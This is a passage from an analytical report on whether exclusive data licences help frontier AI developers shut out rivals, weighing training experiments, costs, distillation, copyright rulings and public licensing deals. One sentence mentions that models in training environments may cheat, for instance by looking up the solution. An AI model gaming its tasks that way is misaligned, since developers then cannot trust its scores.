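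A third collection did much better. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a mix of permissively licensed text, other material its developers considered low-risk, and a large amount of synthetic data. In Nezhurina and colleagues' tests, the largest model trained on it had almost the same average score as one trained on FineWeb-Edu. It caught up almost entirely through two tests that reward practice with questions and instructions, where it scored 39% against 26% and 49% against 21%. The FineWeb-Edu model led by 64% to 59% across the other nine, so the synthetic exercises had improved some abilities without making up for what the web pages taught.

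Nezhurina and colleagues also found good evidence that skill in selecting data matters. They trained a model on one trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a carefully filtered collection of web text. It matched another developer's model of the same size using about one-eleventh of the computing power. A rival that selects its data this well could make up for many archives it can't license.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a more specialised experiment, in which a small model for judging the evidence in articles was just 1.2 percentage points less accurate when its final training used only permissively licensed articles. That restriction also cut the number of articles from 2,657 to 1,431, so the loss could be due to the smaller number of articles, their content, or both.

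Most of these experiments removed far more data than an exclusive licence would. A rival that lost one newspaper group's archive would still have the rest of the web, its own purchased data and whatever it had already collected.

### From small models to the frontier

All of these models are much smaller than frontier models, and they were trained on much less text. The table includes Qwen3 8B, itself a small model, for comparison.

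| Experiment or model | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, main comparison | 1.5 billion | 100 billion |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, largest models on all nine collections | 1.7 billion | 300 billion |
| De la Rosa and colleagues, trained from scratch | 7 billion | about 256 billion |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 7 billion | 1 and 2 trillion |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion |

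As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, larger models memorise more of their training data, so they might learn more from a rare archive. They can also answer hard scientific questions that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would get wrong whatever it was trained on. Small experiments may therefore understate the value of specialist material.

But a frontier developer trains on so much text that any one archive is a tiny part of it, and much of what a model would learn from the archive will appear elsewhere. The Norwegian result is consistent with this, since protected text helped less when the starting model had already been trained on more text. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the gaps between most collections widened as models grew, while MixtureVitae rose from near the bottom to the middle. These trends are not a reliable guide to results at the frontier. Still, a single newspaper archive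 seems unlikely to determine who can build a capable general model, though a frontier developer without it might notice a small loss.

### Spending on data and on computing power

Developers spend far more on computing power than on data. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on RL environments. They compare this with a projected $19 billion or so for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. The computing power used to train a model on a single task also typically costs more than the task itself.

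OpenAI's total computing bill is larger because the company also has to serve customers. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, as Epoch AI reports. The News Corp licence reportedly costs about $50 million a year, or about a thousandth of that. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, puts Anthropic's total spending at $9.7 billion, 70% of it on computing, which leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff and data. Anthropic's computing costs are growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

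A company that can raise enough money to train a frontier model can also pay for a good deal of data, so the price of ordinary licences is unlikely to stop it. This supports Abbott and Marar's view that data are one capital cost among several, and not the largest.

Data can be important even if they sell for little, because their price depends heavily on how many owners are selling and how strong those owners' legal rights are. An archive could be cheap because it has many substitutes, or because its owner fears that developers will copy it without paying.

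Low data costs could make it more affordable to exclude rivals. If OpenAI paid 50 owners $100 million a year each for sole rights to their data, it would spend $5 billion a year, equal to 10% of its computing bill. Any benefit would depend on whether rivals could replace the material.

### Making the data instead of buying them

An exclusive contract for an RL environment covers only that environment, so rivals can build or order a similar one. Startups already make copies of Slack, Airbnb and Excel to train models on office work. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI developers were making substantially more of this material in-house. Doing so lets them avoid suppliers' margins, keep their training priorities secret and have exclusive use of the data without a licence.

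The need for quality limits how fast a rival can replace an environment. One researcher complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. Developers also have to stop models from earning high scores by cheating, for instance by looking up the solution, and that takes many rounds of correction. Barber and Denain's interviewees said quality control was harder than finding experts. A rival can probably replace a missing set of tasks, but it may lose several months doing so.

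Synthetic data work best where a computer can check the answer. A model might attempt a programming problem 100 times, and automatic tests can pick out the attempts that work. The developer then trains the next model on those solutions without needing anyone's archive. Abbott and Marar cite an experiment in which models trained only on synthetic images outperformed models trained on the corresponding real images.

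But practice on generated problems can't teach a model what is in a newspaper's unpublished notes. Abbott and Marar concede that synthetic data can't fully replace real data. In the research they cite on model collapse, models lost rare cases first, and a specialist archive is often valuable because of its rare cases. Synthetic text may also raise legal doubts. Kandpal and colleagues left it out of the Common Pile because it was unclear whether anyone could openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

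### Learning from a competitor's model

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could let a rival benefit from data it never had. Suppose Developer A has sole rights to a medical archive. Developer B sends A's model thousands of medical questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. B never sees the archive, and the archive's owner hasn't broken its exclusive agreement with A. However, B gets only what A's model absorbed from the archive and includes in its answers.

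Distillation has become a dispute between governments. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of “industrial-scale” distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters, 2026). The practice isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

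Epoch AI says followers can also skip many expensive experiments by reading publications, hearing rumours about what worked and studying how a leading model behaves. By Voronoi's figures, the Chinese developer Z.ai spends about a thirtieth as much as Anthropic. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first in cyber capabilities among models with downloadable weights and placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

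Distillation lets a company stay fairly close to the frontier on a much smaller budget, which makes it hard for any exclusive licence to keep competitors far behind. But a follower has to wait for the leader's model, and the leader can restrict access or block suspicious accounts. Distillation is also less help to a developer trying to overtake the licensee.

### Data that are harder to replace

Old news is easier to replace than today's news. Removing news publishers from the training data didn't lower scores in Fan and colleagues' tests on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, but other websites had had plenty of time to describe the events in those questions. A chatbot without a retrieval licence may have to wait for other outlets to repeat a story published that morning.

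Specialist archives are harder to replace when their information has never appeared elsewhere. An engineering company's records of failed designs, for example, could teach a model things that no textbook covers. The small medical gap that Fan and colleagues found came from web pages, most of which had some public equivalent. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a large private archive at frontier scale, where an exclusive licence would be most likely to matter.

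Records of how people use a product are also hard to copy. Barber and Denain report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. A rival can hire programmers to produce similar data, but those programmers may not run into the same problems as thousands of paying customers. Abbott and Marar reply that user numbers matter less as a model becomes more specialised, because the data have to suit the task. This helps a newcomer with a narrow product more than one building a general-purpose model.

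Public data can also become private. Abbott and Marar list xAI's Grok among models trained entirely on publicly available web data. According to a source they cite, Grok learned partly from posts on X, which has since restricted the use of its posts for training. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shopping site, according to Barber and Denain, so developers that want to train agents to shop there may have to settle for a copy of the site.

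Even a small loss of quality can matter in long tasks, where errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and another 97%. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model finishes 67% of its tasks and the second only 54%. Barber and Denain found growing demand for training material for longer tasks, so a one-point difference on a short test may understate the difference customers would notice.

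Abbott and Marar point out that businesses can use software that sends each request to whichever model suits it best. This protects a rival that is weaker in only one field, because customers can keep using it for everything else. But if a competitor gains a small lead in most fields, the same software makes it easy for customers to switch to it.

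## The case that paying for licences, exclusive or not, favours large developers

High fees can keep a small developer out of the market even if every data owner is willing to sell to it. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) argue in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* that large AI companies may be helping to create this problem. When they pay for material that copyright law might let them use for free, courts become more likely to make later entrants pay too.

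### The same licence bill on three budgets

Suppose a competitive model needs a set of licences that costs $100 million a year, and owners charge every developer the same price. This figure and those below are invented.

| Developer | Annual budget | Users | Licence bill as a share of budget | Licence bill per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 200 million | 0.5% | $0.50 |
| Medium | $2 billion | 20 million | 5% | $5 |
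| Startup | $200 million | 1 million | 50% | $100 |

The bill would hardly affect the large developer, but it would leave the startup with only half its budget for computing power and staff. If the licences come from 200 owners and each contract costs $50,000 in lawyers' time, negotiating adds another $10 million, which is 5% of the startup's budget and 0.05% of the large developer's.

The startup's disadvantage depends on the price being flat. A fee of 1% of sales would take the same share of revenue from all three. Selling data to one customer doesn't use it up, so an owner could also charge the startup much less for the same archive and still gain from the sale, provided its larger customers didn't then demand the same discount. Frontier developers spend many times this amount on computing power, so a flat bill of this size is a bigger obstacle to starting out than to competing at the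 frontier, unless the law comes to require payment for far more material.

### How a voluntary payment can change the law

American judges weigh four factors when they decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The fourth factor usually concerns lost sales. Someone who copies a novel and gives it away reduces the publisher's sales, but language models rarely produce anything close enough to a particular work to replace it.

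Owners can also claim that they lost a licence fee, if a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a case from the 1990s, an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles. Publishers were already selling photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, so the appeals court counted the unpaid fees as harm to their market.

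When plaintiffs began suing generative AI companies in 2022, there was no established market in training licences, so a developer could argue that copyright owners had lost no fees. OpenAI has since paid News Corp for a licence, and Amazon has paid The New York Times. A startup sued after those deals would find that argument harder to make, because a judge can see that publishers sell training rights and that the startup didn't buy them.

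Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence". A company raises its rivals' costs by accepting a cost it could have avoided, and gains if they suffer more. OpenAI trained its early models without paying for licences and grew large enough to afford them later. A newcomer has to pay before it has any customers, or go to court with a weaker defence than OpenAI had.

Lemley and Noti-Victor point to a precedent in music. For almost a decade, streaming services paid a royalty they arguably didn't owe. By their account, it was then uncontroversial for Congress to make the payments mandatory.

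Data owners want such precedents too. *The AI reckoning for publishers and platforms* (2025), from the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, describes each new licensing deal as a demonstration of the fourth factor. The Copyright Clearance Center expects new agreements to make it harder for defendants to show that there is no licensing market. An owner may therefore sell its first training licence cheaply, because the sale strengthens its claims against everyone who hasn't paid. Tech Policy Press' *How the emerging market for AI training data is eroding Big Tech's...* reports that agencies have also appeared to license the work of individual authors, photographers and video makers. A licensing market could develop without any large developer intending to harm its rivals.

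### What American courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted training on books but not the storage of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

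In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought other authors might win by showing "market dilution", in which large numbers of AI-written books reduce sales of human-written ones. If later judges adopt that theory, developers could have to pay even if no one had bought a licence before.

Lemley and Noti-Victor say the developers won their two cases partly because no licensing market existed when the suits began. But both judges refused to count lost training fees. Chhabria considered counting them circular, because any unpaid use deprives the owner of a fee, so owners would always win on this factor. Under that approach, OpenAI's contracts don't weaken a startup's defence.

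The Third Circuit, an appeals court, has since taken a different view in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Ross, a startup founded by three University of Toronto students, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, refused to license its material for this, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence* recounts. Ross then paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos. The contractor's writers based the memos' questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law.

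In September 2026, the judges upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying wasn't fair use. Because Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, they called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

On the fourth factor, Mills quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was using the headnotes to train its own products, and the judges held that the lack of licences to outsiders didn't disprove a market. The trial judge had already called data for training legal AI an obvious potential market (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*). Ross therefore lost on this factor even though no large developer had bought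 a licence to the headnotes. If other courts follow the same reasoning, voluntary deals will matter less than Lemley and Noti-Victor suppose, because a potential market will be enough for a developer to lose on this factor.

The decision is narrower than Mills's headline suggests. Ross's software only retrieved existing passages, and the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Lawyers still expected litigants to test the decision's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

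*New York Times v. OpenAI* is one of those cases. In early November 2026, the judge had not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. The federal government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which asked to file a brief supporting neither party, considers training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

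The appeals court in New York has set precedents on both sides. It decided *Texaco*, but in 2015 it also held that Google could scan books for a search tool without paying, even though publishers might have sold licences for that.

### How these outcomes affect an exclusive licence

| If US courts decide that... | A newcomer... | An exclusive licence... |
|---|---|---|
| Training on lawfully obtained copies is fair use, whatever others have paid | Pays for copies and access, but not for permission | Shuts out rivals only if they can't get the material another way |
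| Training isn't fair use where a licensing market exists or is developing | Must pay for archives that have such a market | Stops rivals from training on the archive, even if it is on the open web |
| Training generally requires permission | Needs licences for nearly everything | Has the same legal force, and rivals have fewer free substitutes |

The middle outcome could be especially hard for a rival. One developer's exclusive licence would be evidence of a licensing market, which would weaken the rival's fair use defence, but the rival couldn't buy a licence itself. A judge might have some sympathy, but Ross's fair use defence failed even though Thomson Reuters had refused to license its headnotes.

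Owners could still restrict access to their text if OpenAI won a broad victory. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had broken their websites' terms and bypassed technical protections. Claims like these concern how a developer got the text, so they could succeed even if training on it is fair.

EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining, which most lawyers think includes AI training, unless the owner has reserved its rights. An owner that reserves its rights can then sell permission to a single buyer, so an exclusive licence can block other developers from using the material. The EU's AI Act also requires companies offering general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

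Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model there generally needs permission. But it can train the model elsewhere. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a High Court judge held in November 2025 that an image model trained abroad wasn't itself an infringing copy.

Exclusive permission probably matters least in Japan, which allows commercial training unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. But official guidance lists copying a database sold for data analysis as an example of such harm, so an existing market for data can weaken the legal position of a developer that copies it without paying.

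### Why large developers pay

Lemley and Noti-Victor acknowledge that companies also pay for licences to avoid uncertain lawsuits, and that hurting competitors may just be an added benefit. But they doubt that caution fully explains the deals, since the same companies are fighting dozens of other copyright cases in which new licences could count against them.

A more ordinary explanation is that many of the deals buy access. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has filed a brief supporting fair use in the *New York Times* case, notes that Reddit couldn't sue an AI company for copyright infringement over its users' posts, because it has only a non-exclusive licence to them. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for a reliable feed. Sag describes OpenAI's deals with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer as payment for paywalled articles and for the right to summarise them in ChatGPT's answers.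 If he is right, judges could reasonably give these deals little weight as evidence of what permission to train is worth.

Excluding startups would also have to be worth the cost. Suppose a large developer pays $100 million a year for permission it doesn't need, and the resulting precedent drives out a competitor with annual sales of $1 billion. If 40% of those sales go to the large developer and half of that revenue is profit, it gains $200 million a year. If the competitor's sales were only $200 million, the developer would gain $40 million, less than it paid. Other large developers would benefit from the precedent too, so each would prefer someone else to pay for it.

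OpenAI would be taking a much larger risk in its own case. US law sets statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work. If all 10.8 million works qualified and OpenAI lost on every one, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. Many works may not qualify, since the owner must have registered the copyright in time. Even so, it is hard to believe that OpenAI is weakening its defence to disadvantage startups. In October 2026, it published excerpts from 20 briefs in favour of fair use, and a win on those arguments would help newcomers too.

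A large developer's licences could still harm newcomers, whatever its reasons for signing them. Lemley and Noti-Victor therefore want courts to discount licences that may have come from anticompetitive acquiescence when deciding whether training is fair use. Judges would struggle to identify such licences, because the terms are usually confidential and a company's motives are often mixed. A simpler version of the proposal ignores motive and gives existing licences little weight, whoever signed them, if training is different enough from the work's original purpose. Lemley and Noti-Victor also want judges to check settlements for harm to outsiders, as one judge did when he rejected a settlement over Google Books.

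The proposal would help startups, but also every AI company now defending a copyright suit. Lemley discloses that he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these cases and has represented Meta in others. However, he published an article on his objection to the circular argument in 2007, long before these cases. The proposal would reduce publishers' bargaining power. They could charge for access but would find it harder to charge for permission alone.

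### Why licences can't cover the whole web

Sag argues that licences could never supply the trillions of tokens that leading language models train on. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and by his calculation The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much. At that rate, roughly 47 million tokens a year, 170 years of the newspaper would come to about 8 billion tokens, or around 0.05% of Llama 3's training data. The text would also lack the variety that a general-purpose model needs.

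A developer can agree a price with a magazine group, which controls a large collection, but not with everyone who has written a blog post. A single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so finding its owner and drawing up a contract would cost more than the text is worth. There are few large owners like Reddit or Condé Nast, and the big technology companies already own some of the others.

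Music has a partial solution in ASCAP, an American collecting society that sells licences covering the work of huge numbers of songwriters and pays them according to how often people play their songs. Nobody can reliably trace which texts influenced a model's answer, so Sag thinks a similar body for AI would have to divide its income equally. If it collected $1 billion a year and had 500 million claimants, each would be due $2, and making each payment could easily cost more than that. He expects that only large owners would receive any money and the fee would work more like a tax.

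If Sag is right, the existing deals show at most that a licensing market is possible for large, organised collections, not for the web as a whole. A court that accepted this could make developers pay for newspaper archives but let them train on ordinary web pages for free. A newcomer's bill would then be closer to the $100 million in the example than to an unaffordable sum.

If courts required permission for all training data, established developers would gain an advantage from their scale. A newcomer couldn't license the web and would have to rely largely on openly licensed text, which is scarce. Established developers would face claims over their past training, but they might settle them and keep their models, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*. Or they might have to discard the models and start again, which Lemley and Noti-Victor consider likely if training is ruled illegal. The benefit to established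 developers therefore depends on the penalty as well as on whether training is lawful.

### Whether owners would sue a startup

A stricter rule affects a company only if someone enforces it. In a July 2026 reply to Lemley and Noti-Victor, Shishene Jing, a lawyer who investigated the AI industry for the Federal Trade Commission, argues that data owners have little reason to sue small developers. A copyright case requires years of work and expert witnesses whether the defendant has four employees or thousands, but a startup that loses can pay very little.

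Suppose a case costs the owner $10 million and has an even chance of succeeding. The expected gain from suing a company that could pay $500 million is $240 million after costs, while suing a startup with $4 million in the bank brings an expected loss of $8 million. A newspaper may also win public sympathy by suing Google, but look like a bully if it sues a few young engineers.

Jing finds the same pattern in the cases that owners have brought. The defendants are almost all well-funded companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Midjourney, although small AI startups far outnumber them. She compares this with American patent litigation, where companies that buy patents in order to sue tend to choose cash-rich defendants. If one company holds a standard deviation more cash than another, its odds of being sued this way are about twice as high.

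This is reasonable evidence that poor startups can often train without paying. But we would see the same pattern if owners first sued the companies that had copied the most and had the most users. Lists of lawsuits also leave out any startup that paid after a threatening letter, changed its training data or never found investors.

Ross is an important exception. It was a small startup and is now defunct, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Jing argues that no owner would want to set a leading precedent against a company that folded during the case, yet Thomson Reuters did. It had more than damages to gain, because some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross. An owner that competes with a startup may find it worthwhile to sue even if it never collects damages. That applies to owners that sell their own AI products, but not to most newspapers.

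Having little money also does little to protect a company from lawsuits if it is trying to reach the frontier. It must raise billions of dollars for computing power, which makes it worth suing. Jing's argument is therefore strongest for small companies with narrow products and weakest for the few that could make the frontier less concentrated.

She considers the objection that investors might avoid startups that could face copyright claims. She answers that well-informed investors will know that owners rarely sue poor companies. That may reassure someone funding a small business, but investors in a would-be frontier developer are betting on it becoming rich. She adds that any precedent will come from a case against a large company, but a ruling against OpenAI could still count against a startup.

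Jing warns that small developers could lose their protection if owners organise. A collective licensing body could offer standard licences and bring standard claims, which would make each extra case cheap. Some patent owners already work similarly: they send small businesses thousands of near-identical letters and settle for a few thousand dollars each. Collective licensing bodies could also make it easier for startups to buy licences, so their effect on entry would depend largely on what they charged.

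She concludes that exclusive licences are the more lasting threat to competition. A startup might ignore an ordinary licence fee for years without anyone suing it, but it can't train on a private archive that only a competitor has.

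## How many data licences are exclusive

Radsch judges that exclusive licences between data owners and AI developers are very rare, and the publicly known deals are consistent with this. As far as their published terms show, none of the large deals gives a frontier developer lasting, sole rights to train on an archive. But most contracts are confidential, and sellers of RL environments do offer exclusivity at a much higher price.

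### Sorting the public deals

Non-exclusive licences are the norm, according to Rob Kelly's study of 44 AI content deals for Media and the Machine, *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. Kelly once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business and has tracked AI content deals since January 2023. He named six sellers with non-exclusive terms: Shutterstock, Reddit, Axel Springer, the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Informa. He didn't publish the clauses, so readers have only his account of them.

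An owner's later sales to other buyers are better evidence, because an exclusive licence would normally prevent them. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations firm's compilation of press reports, lists 24 sellers with OpenAI deals as of late November 2026. The table sorts them by their other reported deals and by Kelly's notes.

| Public evidence on exclusivity | Number | Sellers |
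|---|---|---|
| Reported exclusive training licence | 0 | None |
| Another large developer also bought training rights | 3 | News Corp, Reddit, Shutterstock |
| Kelly describes the terms as non-exclusive | 3 | Associated Press, Axel Springer, The Atlantic |
| Another large developer bought content, but perhaps only to show in answers | 11 | Financial Times, Le Monde, Prisa, People Inc., Condé Nast, Hearst, Axios, The Guardian, The Washington Post, Folha, Times of India |
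| No other large buyer listed | 7 | Vox Media, Schibsted, Stack Overflow, Village Media, Indian Express, LVMH's media division, Groupe Figaro |

Shutterstock reportedly earned more than $100 million by selling training rights to OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Google and Apple. For the 11 sellers in the fourth row, a second deal is weaker evidence against exclusivity. Le Monde supplies Meta's chatbot with current news, which it could do even if OpenAI had the sole right to train on the newspaper's archive. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, notes that Google's first AI deals with publishers didn't mention licensing. So 18 of the 24 sellers could still have an exclusive training clause, although some of their contracts may include no training rights.

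The seven sellers with no other large buyer may not have found one yet. Four of them signed with OpenAI only between September and November 2026. The list omits a partnership that Stack Overflow announced with Google in February 2024.

The list gives no price for 19 of the 24 licences. It also includes no case in which OpenAI gets earlier access, a lower price or more complete data than other developers, but companies have little reason to announce such terms.

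Many more contracts may be entirely private. In *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026), Kelly counts 91 public deals and cites a guess by JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, that 50 to 100 private deals exist for each public one. That would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private deals. Even if the guess is ten times too high, most deals are private, and the public ones are probably not typical. A developer that wanted to keep data from its rivals might prefer not to announce the deal, though a rival would find out when it tried to buy the same data.

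### News Corp and Reddit sold to several developers

OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, García's main example of a data moat, didn't stop a large competitor from getting access to the archive. The two companies signed the five-year agreement in May 2024, and its reported value of $250 million includes both cash and credits for using OpenAI's technology. The agreement doesn't cover News Corp's book publisher, HarperCollins, or its news database, Factiva.

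In March 2026, Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta may train on story archives and retrieve new articles for its users. OpenAI's contract with News Corp still had more than three years to run, so either it was never exclusive for training or an initial exclusive period had already ended.

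The prices suggest that OpenAI's licence with News Corp was never exclusive. Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to the same amount each year as OpenAI does, for material it knew a competitor already had. Exclusive rights should have cost OpenAI much more. News Corp also announced an AI deal with Apple in October 2025, and Google agreed to pay it $5 million to $6 million a year to develop AI-related content and products, according to Patel in *As Tech Firms Prioritize AI in News Dealings, Other Deals Get Cut*.

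Google signed an agreement with Reddit three months before OpenAI did in May 2024, yet both García and Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, called OpenAI's agreement exclusive. The magazine also reported a marketing professor's view that the agreement gave OpenAI "a leg up" on competitors. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that OpenAI pays Reddit an estimated $70 million a year and Google pays $60 million.

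Still, a licence can become exclusive in practice when an owner stops selling to others. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Google's deal with Reddit was about to expire and that Reddit had discussed ending Google's right to train on its posts. Google's AI answers were reducing visits to other websites, so Reddit's managers doubted that the deal still suited them. Reddit could afford not to renew, since data licensing brought in only $39 million of its $663 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

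Reddit had not announced a renewal of its data licences by its third-quarter report, according to Mythos' *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*. If it renewed with OpenAI but not with Google, Google would keep the models it had already trained, but OpenAI would gain an advantage in recent posts without paying for exclusivity. TechWyse's *Reddit CEO Says AI Models Depend on Platform Data* reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said the company is "open for business". This suggests that Reddit does not plan to sell to only one developer.

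### The New York Times and Amazon

The New York Times signed its first AI licence with Amazon in May 2025. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) describes a multiyear deal that lets Amazon train its language models on Times articles and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. The deal also covers the newspaper's cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, but not Wirecutter, its product review site. Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*.

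It is unknown whether Amazon's rights to New York Times content are exclusive. Axios mentions no exclusivity clause, and Amazon declined to comment for Digiday's *Amazon and The New York Times’ AI deal signals a new wave*. A former Times executive told Digiday that the newspaper was now "open for business under the right terms and conditions". This suggests that Amazon did not buy sole rights, but the executive had left the Times and spoke anonymously.

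For now, Amazon may be the only large developer with the New York Times's permission to train on its articles, because the Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft instead of licensing to them. Amazon pays nothing extra for this exclusivity, but could lose it whenever the Times settles. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly says he expects the Times to settle with OpenAI.

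### Disney and OpenAI

The best-known exclusive deal, between Disney and OpenAI, collapsed before anyone could use it. In December 2025, Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let people put more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars in videos made with OpenAI's Sora and images made with ChatGPT. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney would buy $1 billion of OpenAI shares, receive warrants to buy more later, and become a major OpenAI customer. The companies still had to negotiate the final contracts when the deal was announced.

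Disney's announcement of its deal with OpenAI didn't mention exclusivity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*, reported that the deal would be exclusive for part of its three years. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told CNBC that the exclusivity would last one year, according to RightsTech's *Disney’s OpenAI deal is exclusive for just one year*. After that, Disney could make similar deals with other AI companies.

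Reports also disagreed about whether the agreement allowed training. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a three-year exclusive agreement that let OpenAI train its Sora app to depict Disney's characters. 92.9 The Wave, an American radio station, reported that the agreement prohibited training on Disney's content, and Piracy Monitor's *Disney invests $1B in OpenAI, licenses 200 copyrighted characters* quotes a similar report from Variety.

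If the agreement did prohibit training, OpenAI was buying exclusive permission for its models' outputs. Sag told Fortune (2025) that deals like this make otherwise illegal outputs legal, whether or not the training was fair use. A competitor's model might draw Mickey Mouse just as well, but the competitor couldn't lawfully offer the drawings to the public. The exclusive year could have brought Sora more users without making any other developer's model less capable.

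Disney was also acting against companies that had no licence, which would have made OpenAI's permission more valuable. It was suing Midjourney and had just sent Google a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's property.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would close Sora. The company wanted to move computing power and staff to productivity tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TheWrap. Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms, without naming any. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have paid for the character licence entirely in warrants, not cash. OpenAI and Disney never completed the agreement and no money changed hands, according to people familiar with the matter cited by BusinessDay.

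### The shift from training to retrieval

Developers increasingly pay for current material to use in answers. Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that roughly 40% to 50% of deals now emphasise it. The comparison probably overstates the change, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. News Corp's contract with Meta, for example, covers both training and use in answers.

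According to Media and the Machine, Kelly counted 2 deals in 2023 that provided live access or credited the source, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. He projected that 34 of 36 deals would do so in 2026. Neither The Washington Post nor The Guardian mentioned training when announcing its agreement with OpenAI.

Many sellers of retrieval rights want readers or customers in return, which gives them a reason to avoid exclusivity. Yelp's deal with OpenAI lets someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. If Yelp gave OpenAI sole rights, it would lose this kind of business from people who use Gemini or Claude.

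An owner that sells an archive only for training gets no such business in return, so it has less to lose from exclusivity. The academic publisher Wiley earned $23 million from a single sale that gave a developer access to previously published books for training.

### Equity, credits and fuller feeds

Owning shares in a developer could discourage a data owner from supplying that developer's competitors, but the stake would have to be large. TheWrap reports that OpenAI raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion. At that price, Disney's planned $1 billion investment would have bought about 0.14% of the company. If exclusivity had added $10 billion to OpenAI's value, Disney's shares would have gained only about $14 million. The warrants would have increased this gain, but Disney could probably have earned more by licensing its characters to a second developer.

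An AI developer's executive can also own part of a company that sells data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held 8.7% of Reddit when it sold its data to Google in early 2024, according to Robison (2024). He therefore stood to gain from every licence Reddit sold, including those to OpenAI's competitors.

Credits are a cheap way for an established developer to pay. Suppose OpenAI gives a publisher $10 million in credits and spends $4 million on computing to honour them. To match this, a startup with no product the publisher wants would have to offer the full $10 million in cash. Village Media, a Canadian local news publisher, received funding, credits and technical support from OpenAI, with no cash figure disclosed.

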